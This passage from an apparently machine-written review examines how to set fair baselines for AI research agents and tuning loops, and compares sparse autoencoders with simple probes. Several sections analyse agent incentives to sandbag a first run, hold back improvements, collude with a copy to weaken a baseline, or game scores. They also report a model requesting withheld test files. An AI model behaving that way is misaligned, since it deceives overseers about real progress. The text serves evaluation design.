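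The designer should then look up the best known result and, if possible, run the method behind it in the same environment. A large gap, like the one between 35.9 and 2.1 minutes, doesn't have to rule out the task. The designer can let agents start from the old code but score them against a better method. If hardly any attempt would beat the best known method, a graded reward can still show agents whether they are getting closer.

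This tuning needs its own validation data. A designer who tunes the baseline on the test set will make it look stronger than it is, and may then reject real improvements. It is safest to keep one more dataset that neither the designer nor the agents use until the end, and to run the baseline and the few best methods on it once.

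## Can an agent's own previous best serve as its baseline?

A frozen baseline goes out of date once an agent beats it. The designer can keep the comparison demanding by using a moving baseline, the agent's best result so far. This can work as a reward if the designer measures the starting score and retests the final one. But several tests in 2026 found that an agent can keep beating its own record and still do no better than an ordinary tuning program.

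### The keep-if-better loop

The best-known example is Karpathy's loop from the first section, in which an agent keeps a change to a training script only if the score improves. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) splits the work into three files. The agent may rewrite the training script, including the model's architecture and hyperparameters, but not the file that prepares the data and calculates the score. A person writes the instructions in the third file. Each run trains a small language model for five minutes, so the agent runs about 100 experiments a night. The score is the validation error in bits per byte, so lower is better.

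Garry's List reports that the agent kept 15 of 83 changes in one early session. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* reports that 126 experiments in another session lowered the error from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a separate run of about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut a larger model's training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Gains due to luck on the small model wouldn't have carried over to the larger one, so at least part of that run's gain was real.

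Code-evolution systems such as AlphaEvolve apply a similar rule to a population of programs, and mostly build on the highest scorers.

Researchers compared models with themselves well before this. In *Self-Critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie et al., 2017), a model wrote two captions for each picture, the first by sampling each word from its predicted probabilities and the second by always choosing the most likely word. The reward was the first caption's score minus the second caption's score. The subtracted score was a policy-gradient baseline that didn't depend on the sampled caption, so training never rewarded the model for lowering it.

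*Ranked Reward* (Laterre et al., 2018) trained an agent on packing puzzles and rewarded it for beating a chosen percentile of its own recent scores. If the pass mark is the 75th percentile, about a quarter of attempts succeed no matter how good the agent becomes. This avoids a problem with fixed pass marks, where the agent learns little once nearly every attempt passes.

### What the agent earns

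Let *M*₀ be the first score and *M*ₜ the best score after step *t*, with higher scores better. If each step pays only the rise over the best so far, the payments add up to

(*M*₁ − *M*₀) + (*M*₂ − *M*₁) + … + (*M*_T − *M*_{T−1}) = *M*_T − *M*₀

because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. An agent that goes from 70 to 77 earns 7 points in total, whether it gets there in one step or ten.

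If the agent controls the first run, it can raise its total reward by deliberately scoring low on that run. Starting at 60 instead of 70 increases the total from 7 to 17, the same reward as with the sabotaged baseline in the earlier example. The designer can prevent this by running the starting code and recording *M*₀ before the agent begins. *M*₀ is then a constant, so the agent can increase its total only by raising the final best score.

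Penalties for failed experiments change the total reward and can discourage changes that are worth trying. In *AutoResearch-RL*, the reward at each step is the best error so far minus the new error, so a failed experiment earns a negative reward. Suppose a bold change has a 20% chance of adding 6 points and an 80% chance of losing 2. Without a penalty for failure, trying it earns 1.2 points on average. With the penalty, it earns −0.4, so the agent does better to resubmit its current code and earn zero. But a designer who only wants a good final result would want the agent to try the bold change, because the loop discards failed changes anyway.

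A moving baseline can also encourage an agent to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a manager who earns a bonus for beating a target, but whose good results this year raise next year's target. Suppose one extra unit of output earns a bonus *b* now and raises next year's target by one unit, which reduces next year's bonus by *b*. If the manager discounts next year's money at 10%, the extra unit is worth *b* − *b*/1.1, or about 9% of *b*.

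If the reward equals the rise in score, a research agent gains nothing by holding back, because it keeps its improvements and doesn't have to produce them again each year. It does gain by holding back if every new record earns the same reward. An agent that has found a way to score 77 would earn one reward by submitting it at once, but seven by submitting 71, then 72, and so on up to 77. Rewarding only the final result removes this incentive but gives the agent less feedback along the way. Rewarding the size of each rise gives the same total and keeps the feedback, provided the designer measured the first score.

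Whether agents would learn to hold back also depends on how they are trained. If training credits each action only with its own immediate reward, the agent can't learn that a small improvement now makes later rewards easier to get. When the loop runs without training, as in autoresearch, the model doesn't learn from the rewards.

### How luck builds up in the best score

Suppose that an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, and that chance moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. By the arithmetic of tuning runs, the best of them will read about 0.5 points too high. The log will also show steady progress. Run number *t* has a 1 in *t* chance of being the best so far, so after an initial run the agent can expect to keep

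1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

useless changes as improvements. Hacker News has a comment about a real example. The last improvement in Karpathy's published plot changed the random seed from 42 to 137.

A best score inflated by luck also makes real improvements harder to recognise. If the score is 0.5 points too high, a change that truly adds 0.2 points needs another 0.3 points of luck to beat it, which happens about 7% of the time. If the agent instead compares one new run of each version, the improved version scores higher 76% of the time, or 92% if the agent averages four runs of each.

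Remeasuring also lets some bad changes through. With one fresh run of each version, a change that lowers the true score by 0.2 points still scores higher 24% of the time. Averaging four runs of each cuts that to 8%, but each comparison then takes eight runs.

The problem tends to get worse as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) examined logs of agents improving machine-learning code. The share of changes that raised the score fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% in the sixth round and later, and the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. If the noise stays the same while the gains shrink, luck accounts for more of what the agent keeps. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop whose accuracy peaked at the third accepted change and then declined, because later changes only had to clear a threshold no larger than the noise.

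Some newer loops allow for noise between runs. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), a change must beat the current best by a set margin. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a change immediately if its gain is more than twice the standard deviation of a single run, and reruns smaller gains with another seed. The two-standard-deviation threshold is less strict than it sounds because noise affects both scores. If each version ran once, a useless change will clear it about 8% of the time.

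### Testing on fresh data

New seeds remove the luck of a particular training run but not the luck of particular validation examples, which only fresh examples can reveal.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

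Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop had used. Individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many of the gains.

Better measurement didn't make the loops find better instructions, though. Hu and Tang tried a rule that chose a rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also did better on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule ended 1.6 points below the simple keep-if-better rule, a difference that could be due to chance. An inflated record may already work as a crude safety margin, since it blocks many harmful rewrites along with a few good ones. Getting an unbiased score is therefore a safer justification for a final test on fresh data than improving the search.

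In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) found even less real progress in loops that rewrote an agent's prompts and written skills. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, the recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the researchers ran every version eight more times on each task, the gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. In a separate test with 100 candidate skills, choosing between two skills from a single run identified the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance.

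The language models had proposed some useful skills, but the loops couldn't separate them from the rest. Zeng and colleagues point out that this problem may not apply to systems that evolve programs, because many programs give the same score every time and take little compute to rerun. Scores from training runs like Karpathy's vary more than that, but less than scores from an agent attempting a long task.

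Noise can reverse the ranking of two search methods. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared random search with CMA-ES, a standard algorithm that moves its search towards settings that have scored well. During the search, CMA-ES scored 0.707 and random search scored 0.610. When each method's winner was tested on ten new seeds per task, the CMA-ES winner scored 0.596 and the random-search winner scored 0.632. Luck in selection explains why the CMA-ES finalists scored lower on the new seeds, but not why all the random-search finalists scored higher, so the new seeds may have suited one group better.

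### Does the loop beat simple search?

Even an accurately measured rise doesn't show that the agent did better than a much simpler search would have. Fortune (2026) reports that some critics thought Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated search for good models and settings. Unlike an AutoML program, an AI agent can read papers and form hypotheses, but these abilities matter here only if they lead to better results.

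In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this on Karpathy's task. They gave nine search methods 24 hours of processor time each, or around 300 five-minute trials for most, and repeated every search three times. The classical methods could adjust only 14 hyperparameters. They included TPE, which favours settings that resemble earlier successes. Some agents were limited to the same 14 hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the code. Every search started from an error of about 0.991.

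| Search method | Average lowest error | Standard deviation across three searches |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with suggestions from Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rewriting the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

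Ferreira and colleagues conclude that Opus fell just short of the best classical method, but the gap of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between searches, so it is better called a tie. A tie is still a poor result for an agent that could change the whole program, because the classical method was a tuner with 14 settings. The best results came from the hybrid, in which Opus could override CMA-ES on 30% of the trials. This suggests that the model contributed useful information about training but was not very good at running the search by itself.

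People chose the range of values for the 14 hyperparameters, which helped the classical methods, while the agents benefited because the time their language models spent thinking wasn't counted. Each score is the lowest that a search recorded, so luck probably made all of them look better than they should. The agents couldn't look up papers, and stronger models have come out since.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, based on 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro built collision detectors for dashcam videos. Differences in architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores. After 50 experiments, the agents had reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

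This evidence is weaker than the number of experiments suggests. The agents had already run more than 7,000 experiments when Li began counting their 50, after the last of several bugs was fixed, while random search started from nothing. TPE could only choose among experiments that the agents had already run, so it wasn't an independent comparison. The share explained by architecture fell to 50% when every architecture had the same number of experiments. Software bugs had silently affected about 8,975 experiments. Li also gives the best score elsewhere as 0.9245, which is hard to reconcile with 0.985.

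The agents did make one valuable choice, a pretrained video network called V-JEPA 2, which all of the top 100 results used. Among the experiments that used it, the other main architectural choice explained only 3.5% of the variation. Agents may therefore help most when a large design choice is still open. Karpathy's script already had a sensible design, so the agents in the other study had less to discover.

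*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether building on the best programs helps at all. It compares two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, and AIDE, which is designed for data-science contests. The first method asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully, picked at random regardless of their scores.

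| Task | Budget for each problem | Rival | Independent programs matched or beat it | Programs based on random earlier ones matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Data-science contests | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimization | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Many of the differences were small. On packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve scored 2.63598, the method with random earlier programs 2.63590, and independent sampling 2.632. On the problem of how many spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so sophisticated search may still help at a larger scale. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem because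 of the cost.

Reformulating the problem improved results more than changing the search method did. When the researchers reformulated one of the mathematical problems, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better). Expert hints in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in all three runs with hints but in only one of three without them.

Gideoni and colleagues also had the systems design ways for a small language model to answer competition mathematics questions. With three measurements of each design, independent sampling looked better than ShinkaEvolve. With ten, neither was clearly ahead, and both did worse on new questions than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Retesting the top fifth of the designs before choosing a winner largely solved this, and independent sampling then found a design about as good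 as taking the most common of ten answers.

Agents with large budgets can set new records. Prime Intellect gave two agents about 14,000 processor-hours to reduce the number of steps needed to train a language model to a fixed error. After around 10,000 runs, Claude Opus had reached 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990. The agents were good at adjusting hyperparameters and combining existing methods. A tuner with the same number of runs might have found part of this 2% improvement, but we can't tell how much from the human record.

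A designer can compare the agent with a standard tuner given the same starting code and budget. On Karpathy's task, Opus beat the starting code by 0.014, but its margin over the tuner would have been roughly zero.

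## Can a separate party or agent tune the baseline?

A designer can have a separate person or agent tune the baseline and reward them according to how well it scores. The research agent then has no way to weaken it. An AI model can already build a strong baseline with a single half-hour program, so this could take little enough compute to use on many tasks. But nobody seems to have trained two agents this way, and the scheme creates new problems. For example, the tuner might turn the baseline into the new method.

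### How the scheme works

The research agent receives the margin and the tuner receives the baseline's score. Each has its own budget, and neither can see or change the other's runs until both have finished. If the research agent makes *x* tuning runs and the tuner makes *y*, their expected rewards are

research agent: *f*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)

tuner: *g*(*y*)

where *f* and *g* are the scores of the new method and the baseline, as before. The research agent can't affect *g*(*y*), so it can only earn more by improving its own method. The tuner earns more by making the baseline stronger. The table applies this to the toy example, with 20 runs for each side.

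| What happens | New method | Baseline | Research agent's reward | Tuner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides use all their runs | 77 | 76 | 1 | 76 |
| The research agent submits a copy of the old method | 76 | 76 | 0 | 76 |
| The research agent doesn't tune | 71 | 76 | −5 | 76 |
| The tuner doesn't tune | 77 | 70 | 7 | 70 |

The margin returns to 1 point, which is the true gain when both methods are tuned equally, and a copy of the baseline earns nothing. The 7-point margin is still possible, but only if the tuner gives up 6 points of its own reward.

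As with a frozen baseline, the research agent gains more by tuning its method than by having a better idea, unless the designer uses the tuned baseline as a pass mark.

The designer could instead reward the tuner for making the margin small. That gives the tuner the same incentive to improve the baseline, but also a reason to damage the new method if it can. Rewarding the tuner for the baseline's score avoids this problem.

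Designers could also tune every baseline themselves, but this would take too long for a large set of tasks. Two researchers spent seven days tuning the older methods for the weak-to-strong study described earlier. At that rate, the 555 machine-generated tasks of Cai and colleagues would take them more than ten years.

### Can an agent build a strong baseline?

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do this work on 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that each introduced a deep-learning method. The tasks included predicting how well substances dissolve and where proteins sit in a cell. Claude Opus 5 received the training data and the test inputs without their answers. It could write and run one program, limited to 30 minutes on four processors, with no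 graphics processor or pretrained models.

They measured the result as

simple baseline strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (deep-learning method − trivial predictor)

where each term is a score on the paper's own metric. The trivial predictor gives a constant answer, such as the average of the training data, or follows a fixed rule. A strength of 0 means that the automatic baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means that it matches the published method.

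Ellington and colleagues used the median of the model's five separate attempts at each task. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The automatic baseline matched or beat the deep-learning method on 12 tasks. Its strength was below 50% on six tasks, all of which supplied raw sequences, chemical structures or atomic coordinates instead of ready-made tables of features.

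A high percentage can hide a large difference between the baseline and the published method if the trivial predictor is very bad. On the solubility task, the trivial predictor's error is 1.10 and the published method's is 0.95, so a baseline with a strength of 95.5% would have an error of 0.957, almost the same as the published one. On a task about the energies of layered materials, the trivial predictor's error is 211.6 and the published method's is 9.6, so a baseline of the same strength would have an error of 18.7, nearly twice the published one. The 12 matches are easier to interpret, because a strength of 1 means the same thing on every task.

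"Simple" is also a loose description, because the prompt asked for a reasonable baseline and 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a library mainly for neural networks. This matters more to a reader who wants to know whether deep learning was necessary than to a designer who wants a strong baseline.

The other 23 of the 180 attempts produced no usable predictions, 22 of them because of ordinary programming bugs. Counting all 23 as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and doesn't change the median. In the two-party scheme, the research agent would easily beat a baseline that crashed, so the designer should let the tuner fix its program and try again.

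More compute seemed to help a little. Ellington and colleagues compared five budgets on a separate set of nine tasks.

| Budget | Mean strength |
|---|---|
| One program, 30 minutes | 0.88 |
| One program, 150 minutes | 0.88 |
| Best of five 30-minute programs | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
| Five hours of revision | 0.96 |

With only nine tasks, none of these gains was statistically significant. The model could also read more at the longer budgets, because the task documentation often gave the published score and Ellington and colleagues had removed it only for the 30-minute programs. In two of the five-hour attempts, the model used published scores to estimate how well its own submission would do. But the model had access to the same information for the 150-minute programs, which did no better than the 30-minute ones, so knowing the score probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

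The same problem affects the main result. In every attempt on the 36 tasks, the model read the documentation, which gave the score to beat for at least 23 of them. That score shows what is achievable but doesn't reveal the test answers, and a model with only one run has little chance to use it. Claude may also have seen some of the papers or their data during its own training. On the other hand, the published methods may have used far more computing power than a half-hour program. Ellington and colleagues compared against the published numbers without re-running the methods, so they can't separate these effects.

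The study shows that a model can build a strong baseline when asked, but it doesn't test what happens when training rewards one agent for its margin over the baseline and another for the baseline's strength. The closest published experiments have only part of this structure. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), a language model writes programs for both sides of a chase, trying to make the evader better at escaping and the pursuer better at catching it. These programs compete directly, whereas a baseline and a new method are scored separately on the same test.

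In *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026), six agents built a program that plays the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. One agent trained the program, while another evaluated each new version and repeated the test with random seeds not used to choose it. These repeat tests blocked some versions that had looked like improvements. Separating the roles is therefore practical over a long project (20 days and about 10,000 experiments), but the agents did not have opposing rewards, so they had no reason to undermine each other.

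### Equal budgets and fixed rules

Researchers who compare optimizers have been working on fair tuning for longer. *DeepOBS* (2019), a collection of test problems for optimizers, called for giving every method the same computational budget for tuning. But the MovieLens baselines showed that an equal budget helps much less when the person tuning doesn't know where to search.

*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) proposes treating the search range as part of the method. It defines an optimizer as an update rule plus a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. The tester draws random settings from that distribution and reports the expected best score at each tuning budget, using the approach of Dodge and colleagues. The optimizer's inventors would supply the distribution, so they couldn't blame a poor result on the tester's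 choice of range.

Older optimizers had no such distributions, so the team estimated them. For each optimizer, they ran a wide random search on a set of tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to those. They then compared the optimizers on nine tasks. When they tuned only its learning rate, Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, was the most likely to perform best at every budget. Versions of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older, simpler method, were about 20% behind at small budgets and 10% behind at large ones.

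Most of the nine tasks had also been used to estimate the distributions, so the ranges fitted these tasks better than they would fit a new one. The method also rewards optimizers that are easy to tune, which suits someone with a small budget. A designer can use the flat part of the curve to see how good a method can get.

AlgoPerf, a public competition for training algorithms, has rules to make tuning fair. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) describes its two tracks. In the first, entrants submit an algorithm and one search range for all tasks. The organizers draw five settings from the range, train with each, and keep the fastest run that reaches a target score. They repeat this five times and use the median. In the second track, entrants submit an algorithm that needs no outside tuning, and any time it spends adjusting itself counts as training time.

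The organizers tuned a separate baseline for each track. Five entries beat the baseline in the first track, and the winner trained about 28% faster on average. Only one entry beat the baseline in the second track, by about 8%. These gains are smaller than the speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times that inventors of optimizers have typically claimed, though the tasks and the measure differ.

Results from an updated version of the second track support letting someone advocate for the old method. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, ranked 13 entries, each with one fixed setting for nine tasks. The second-place entry was nominally a newer optimizer, AdEMAMix, but its settings made it practically identical to AdamW. In effect, a very well-tuned version of the usual baseline finished ahead of newer rivals such as Muon and Lion. The ranking depended on the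 targets, however, and when the organizers made them 12% easier, Muon rose from sixth place to first.

This kind of competition resembles the two-party scheme, but with human participants. Every entrant wants their own method to do well, the organizers have reason to make the baseline respectable, and nobody can tune a rival's entry badly.

### When the search range decides the winner

Even honest researchers can reach opposite conclusions by searching different hyperparameter ranges. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with an image classifier in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*. When they repeated a well-known comparison that tuned the learning rate but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults, SGD was more accurate than Adam. When they also tuned ε, a number in Adam's formula that prevents division by zero, the two performed about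 equally well. As with the MovieLens scores, readers could not have detected the problem from the confidence intervals.

To work out how to guard against this, Cooper and colleagues imagined a demon that wants to mislead a researcher. The demon can choose any permitted search range and random seed, run as many searches as fit into a time limit *t*, and delete the results it doesn't like. A way of drawing conclusions is safe if no demon could use it to support both a claim *p* and its opposite:

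¬(◇ₜ *Bp* ∧ ◇ₜ *B*¬*p*)

Here *Bp* means that the researcher concludes *p*, ◇ₜ means that a demon with time *t* could reliably bring about what follows the symbol, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

One safe rule is to accept *p* only if the search supports it and no demon could have produced a search supporting "not *p*". A demon can't get both claims past this rule, because accepting "not *p*" requires a search that supports it, and accepting *p* requires that no demon could produce one. But in practice, nobody can check everything a demon might do.

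Their practical version uses random search. The researcher runs *K* × *R* trials, splits them at random into *R* groups of *K*, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. This is provably safe if

*R* ≥ √(*t* e^(*γK*) / *K*)

where *γ* limits how much the permitted search distributions can differ. A demon with four times as much time forces the researcher to use only twice as many groups. But the requirement grows exponentially with *K* and *γ*, so it is affordable only when the permitted ranges are fairly similar.

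Cooper and colleagues tried a looser version on the image classifier, with 200 trials per optimizer. They repeatedly drew small samples of the trials and counted how often each conclusion won a majority vote. "SGD does not beat Adam" won 79% of the time. A researcher who demands 75% agreement would accept it, while one who demands 80% would conclude nothing. The mathematical guarantee covers only the strict version, in which every group must agree.

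The demon represents the worst luck an honest researcher could have, but a research agent trained to maximize its margin over the baseline comes fairly close to it in practice, because it can run many searches and earns more reward when the baseline's range of settings is poor. The two-party scheme addresses this with fewer resources by letting the tuner choose the range. Neither approach guarantees a correct answer, since the best settings could lie outside every range anyone considered.

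### Checking a baseline by running the code

An alternative that uses fewer resources than a tuner is a checker that reviews the research agent's baseline afterwards. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a test of agents as reviewers, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led the project and published it in November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*.

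Reviewers that read only the text did poorly. In a journal that the agents founded, these reviewers caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. An agent editor that read the code did much better. Within 15 minutes it had found a mismatch between code and claims in each of three submissions, one of which used a program that replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

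Another editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. The main conclusion no longer held in 77 of the 156 cases where the criticism was major and in 24 of the 120 where it was minor. About half of the major criticisms were therefore justified, but identifying which ones required an experiment.

The study also gives reason to doubt one of its headline results, that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans (Times Higher Education, *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 2026). The ratings came from two language models that read only the text, and 21 text-only judging setups in the same study failed a simple test with scrambled words. Maier adds that the agents' overall lead came entirely from one of the 35 laboratories.

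Re-running the existing code can't reveal under-tuning, and neither can the integrity checks described earlier. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that beat the best published human result on 86 of 107 research problems. The paper's audit re-runs the code, looks for reward hacking, verifies the citations and compares the written method with the program. To catch an under-tuned baseline, the checker would also have to try new settings, which is the tuner's job.

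### Collusion and shared blind spots

If the tuner and the research agent are copies of one model, they might cooperate. Suppose the tuner leaves its runs unused. The research agent gains 6 points and the tuner loses 6, because their rewards always add up to the new method's score:

(*f* − *g*) + *g* = *f*

Two copies that cared about their combined reward would therefore gain nothing from a weak baseline. But if the designer gives the tuner only half a point for each point of score, the same deal earns the pair 3 extra points. A yes-or-no reward can also give the pair a reason to weaken the baseline. If the research agent submits a copy of the baseline that ties at 76, the tuner can turn the tie into a win by giving up one point of the baseline's score.

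Copies of the same model could plausibly cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that telling language models how similar another player's decision-making was to their own could induce cooperation in strategic games. To help prevent this, designers can use models from different developers, keep each side from learning who the other is, and reward both at the same rate per point.

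They can also set a floor by running a standard search program on the baseline and using its result whenever the tuner does worse. The baseline's original paper can provide another floor. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) tried to reproduce each baseline's published result, where a comparable one existed, before including the baseline in its comparison. A floor is only useful if a badly built baseline would fall below it, and one of these checks was uninformative because a control run without the method also passed.

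Copies can also fail together without colluding, since they tend to overlook the same things. In *No. 036*, a newsletter on AI in science, Torres (2026) reports that one protein-design team found a separate reviewing agent helpful, but that it shared assumptions with the agents whose work it reviewed. If neither agent thinks of a strong older method, such as the linear recommender EASE, careful tuning of a worse one won't help.

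Software that suggests baselines could fill some of these gaps. *AgentExpt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) linked 108,825 AI papers to the baselines they used and trained a system to recommend baselines for a new idea. But the system learned from authors' past choices, so it may repeat a field's habits, which in recommender systems included leaving out the simple methods that would have won.

### A tuner that absorbs the new idea

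A tuner can also make the baseline too strong. In the toy example, if the tuner sees the new method and copies it, the baseline scores 77, the margin falls to zero, and the designer discards a real improvement. This can also happen without copying, because a wide enough search can turn one method into the one it is being compared with. For example, Adam behaves almost exactly like SGD with momentum when ε is very large.

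The designer should therefore fix the old method's code in advance, along with a list of what the tuner may change. AlgoPerf similarly lets entrants write only a few functions, none of which can alter the model being trained. If the tuner finds a useful change outside the list, the designer can enter it as a separate method.

The tuner also shouldn't see the new method, and hiding it probably weakens the baseline only slightly. Ellington and colleagues gave Claude different amounts of information on nine tasks. The median strength of its baselines was 0.88 with the full paper and 0.82 with no paper text, a difference that could be chance. Good instructions about the task itself mattered more. On one task, predicting finger forces from nerve and muscle signals, the strength was 1.01 in the main test but 0.15 without the usual documentation, which included instructions to fit a separate predictor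 for each person and direction of movement.

### Compute, test data and cost

Separate budgets help only if they are comparable. If the research agent gets twenty runs and the tuner ten, the margin is 2 points instead of 1. The designer should log every run on both sides, including failures, and measure the total in processor time when one method takes longer to train. If the budgets can't be made equal, giving the tuner the larger one is safer, although some real improvements will then fail to beat the baseline.

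The tuner also has a reason to exploit test data, since a lucky test score for the baseline raises the tuner's reward and can hide a real improvement by the research agent. Both the tuner and the research agent should therefore choose their settings on validation data, and the designer should score each final choice once on unused data.

Validation scores are good enough for choosing among attempts but not for reporting performance. In Ellington and colleagues' main test, the model's own validation score was higher than its test score in 102 of 153 attempts. Choosing among the attempts by validation score still gave a mean strength of 0.92, close to the 0.93 of the best attempts in hindsight.

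Hiding the test answers also takes more care than removing a column from a file. Ellington and colleagues kept the answers outside the model's working environment and cut off its internet access. They still had to drop one task because the number of times each row appeared in the test file gave away the answer. In eight attempts, the model requested files they had withheld.

Having a second party tune the baseline roughly doubles the computation needed for a single comparison. This can be a serious problem for large experiments, since scoring one entry in AlgoPerf's first track took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. But one tuned baseline can serve many comparisons. If 50 new ideas get 20 runs each, a shared baseline with 20 runs adds only 2% to the total. *AgentExpt* found that in recent years more than 70% of the baselines in AI papers had already appeared in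 earlier years, so there should be many chances to share tuned baselines. The designer would have to tune the baseline again whenever the dataset, time limit or metric changed.

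## How often do simple baselines match complex alignment and interpretability methods?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. In most of their careful comparisons since 2025, simple baselines matched or beat sparse autoencoders, a popular and much more complex method, at practical tasks such as detecting a concept or controlling what a model writes. In alignment training, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend, simple baselines have also matched or beaten complex methods in some comparisons, but complex methods did clearly better in another. The overall rate is unknown because nobody has sampled either field at random.

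### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

When a language model reads text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to predict whether the text has some property, such as being in French. Training a probe takes labeled examples but very little compute.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text. A simple method is to average the activations on texts about a concept, subtract the average on other texts, and add the difference to the model's activations, which pushes its answers towards the concept.

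A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each activation *x* from a few features, which it picks from a very large set:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d* is a feature's learned direction, and each *z* is the strength of that feature in the current activation. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features, so nearly all the *z* values are zero. A typical SAE might have 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers. Another language model usually labels each feature based on texts that activate it. Researchers hope that the features match the concepts the original model uses, and they can steer that model by turning a feature up.

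### Steering and detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting a concept in text and steering a model towards it. It used two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, so the SAEs should have had a feature for each one.

For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a text that contains the concept above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluently it read. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

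| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method that learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
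| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than turning up the matching SAE feature. The other simple methods had mixed results at steering, despite the paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The difference between averages beat the SAE, but the linear probe's direction did worse than the SAE.

The detection gap came mostly from choosing the wrong feature. When Wu and colleagues used the other methods' 144 training examples to pick a feature for each concept, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of its gap to the best method. Counting words did about as well, so many of the concepts may have been easy to recognize from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels partly caused the SAEs' poor results.

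### Choosing better features

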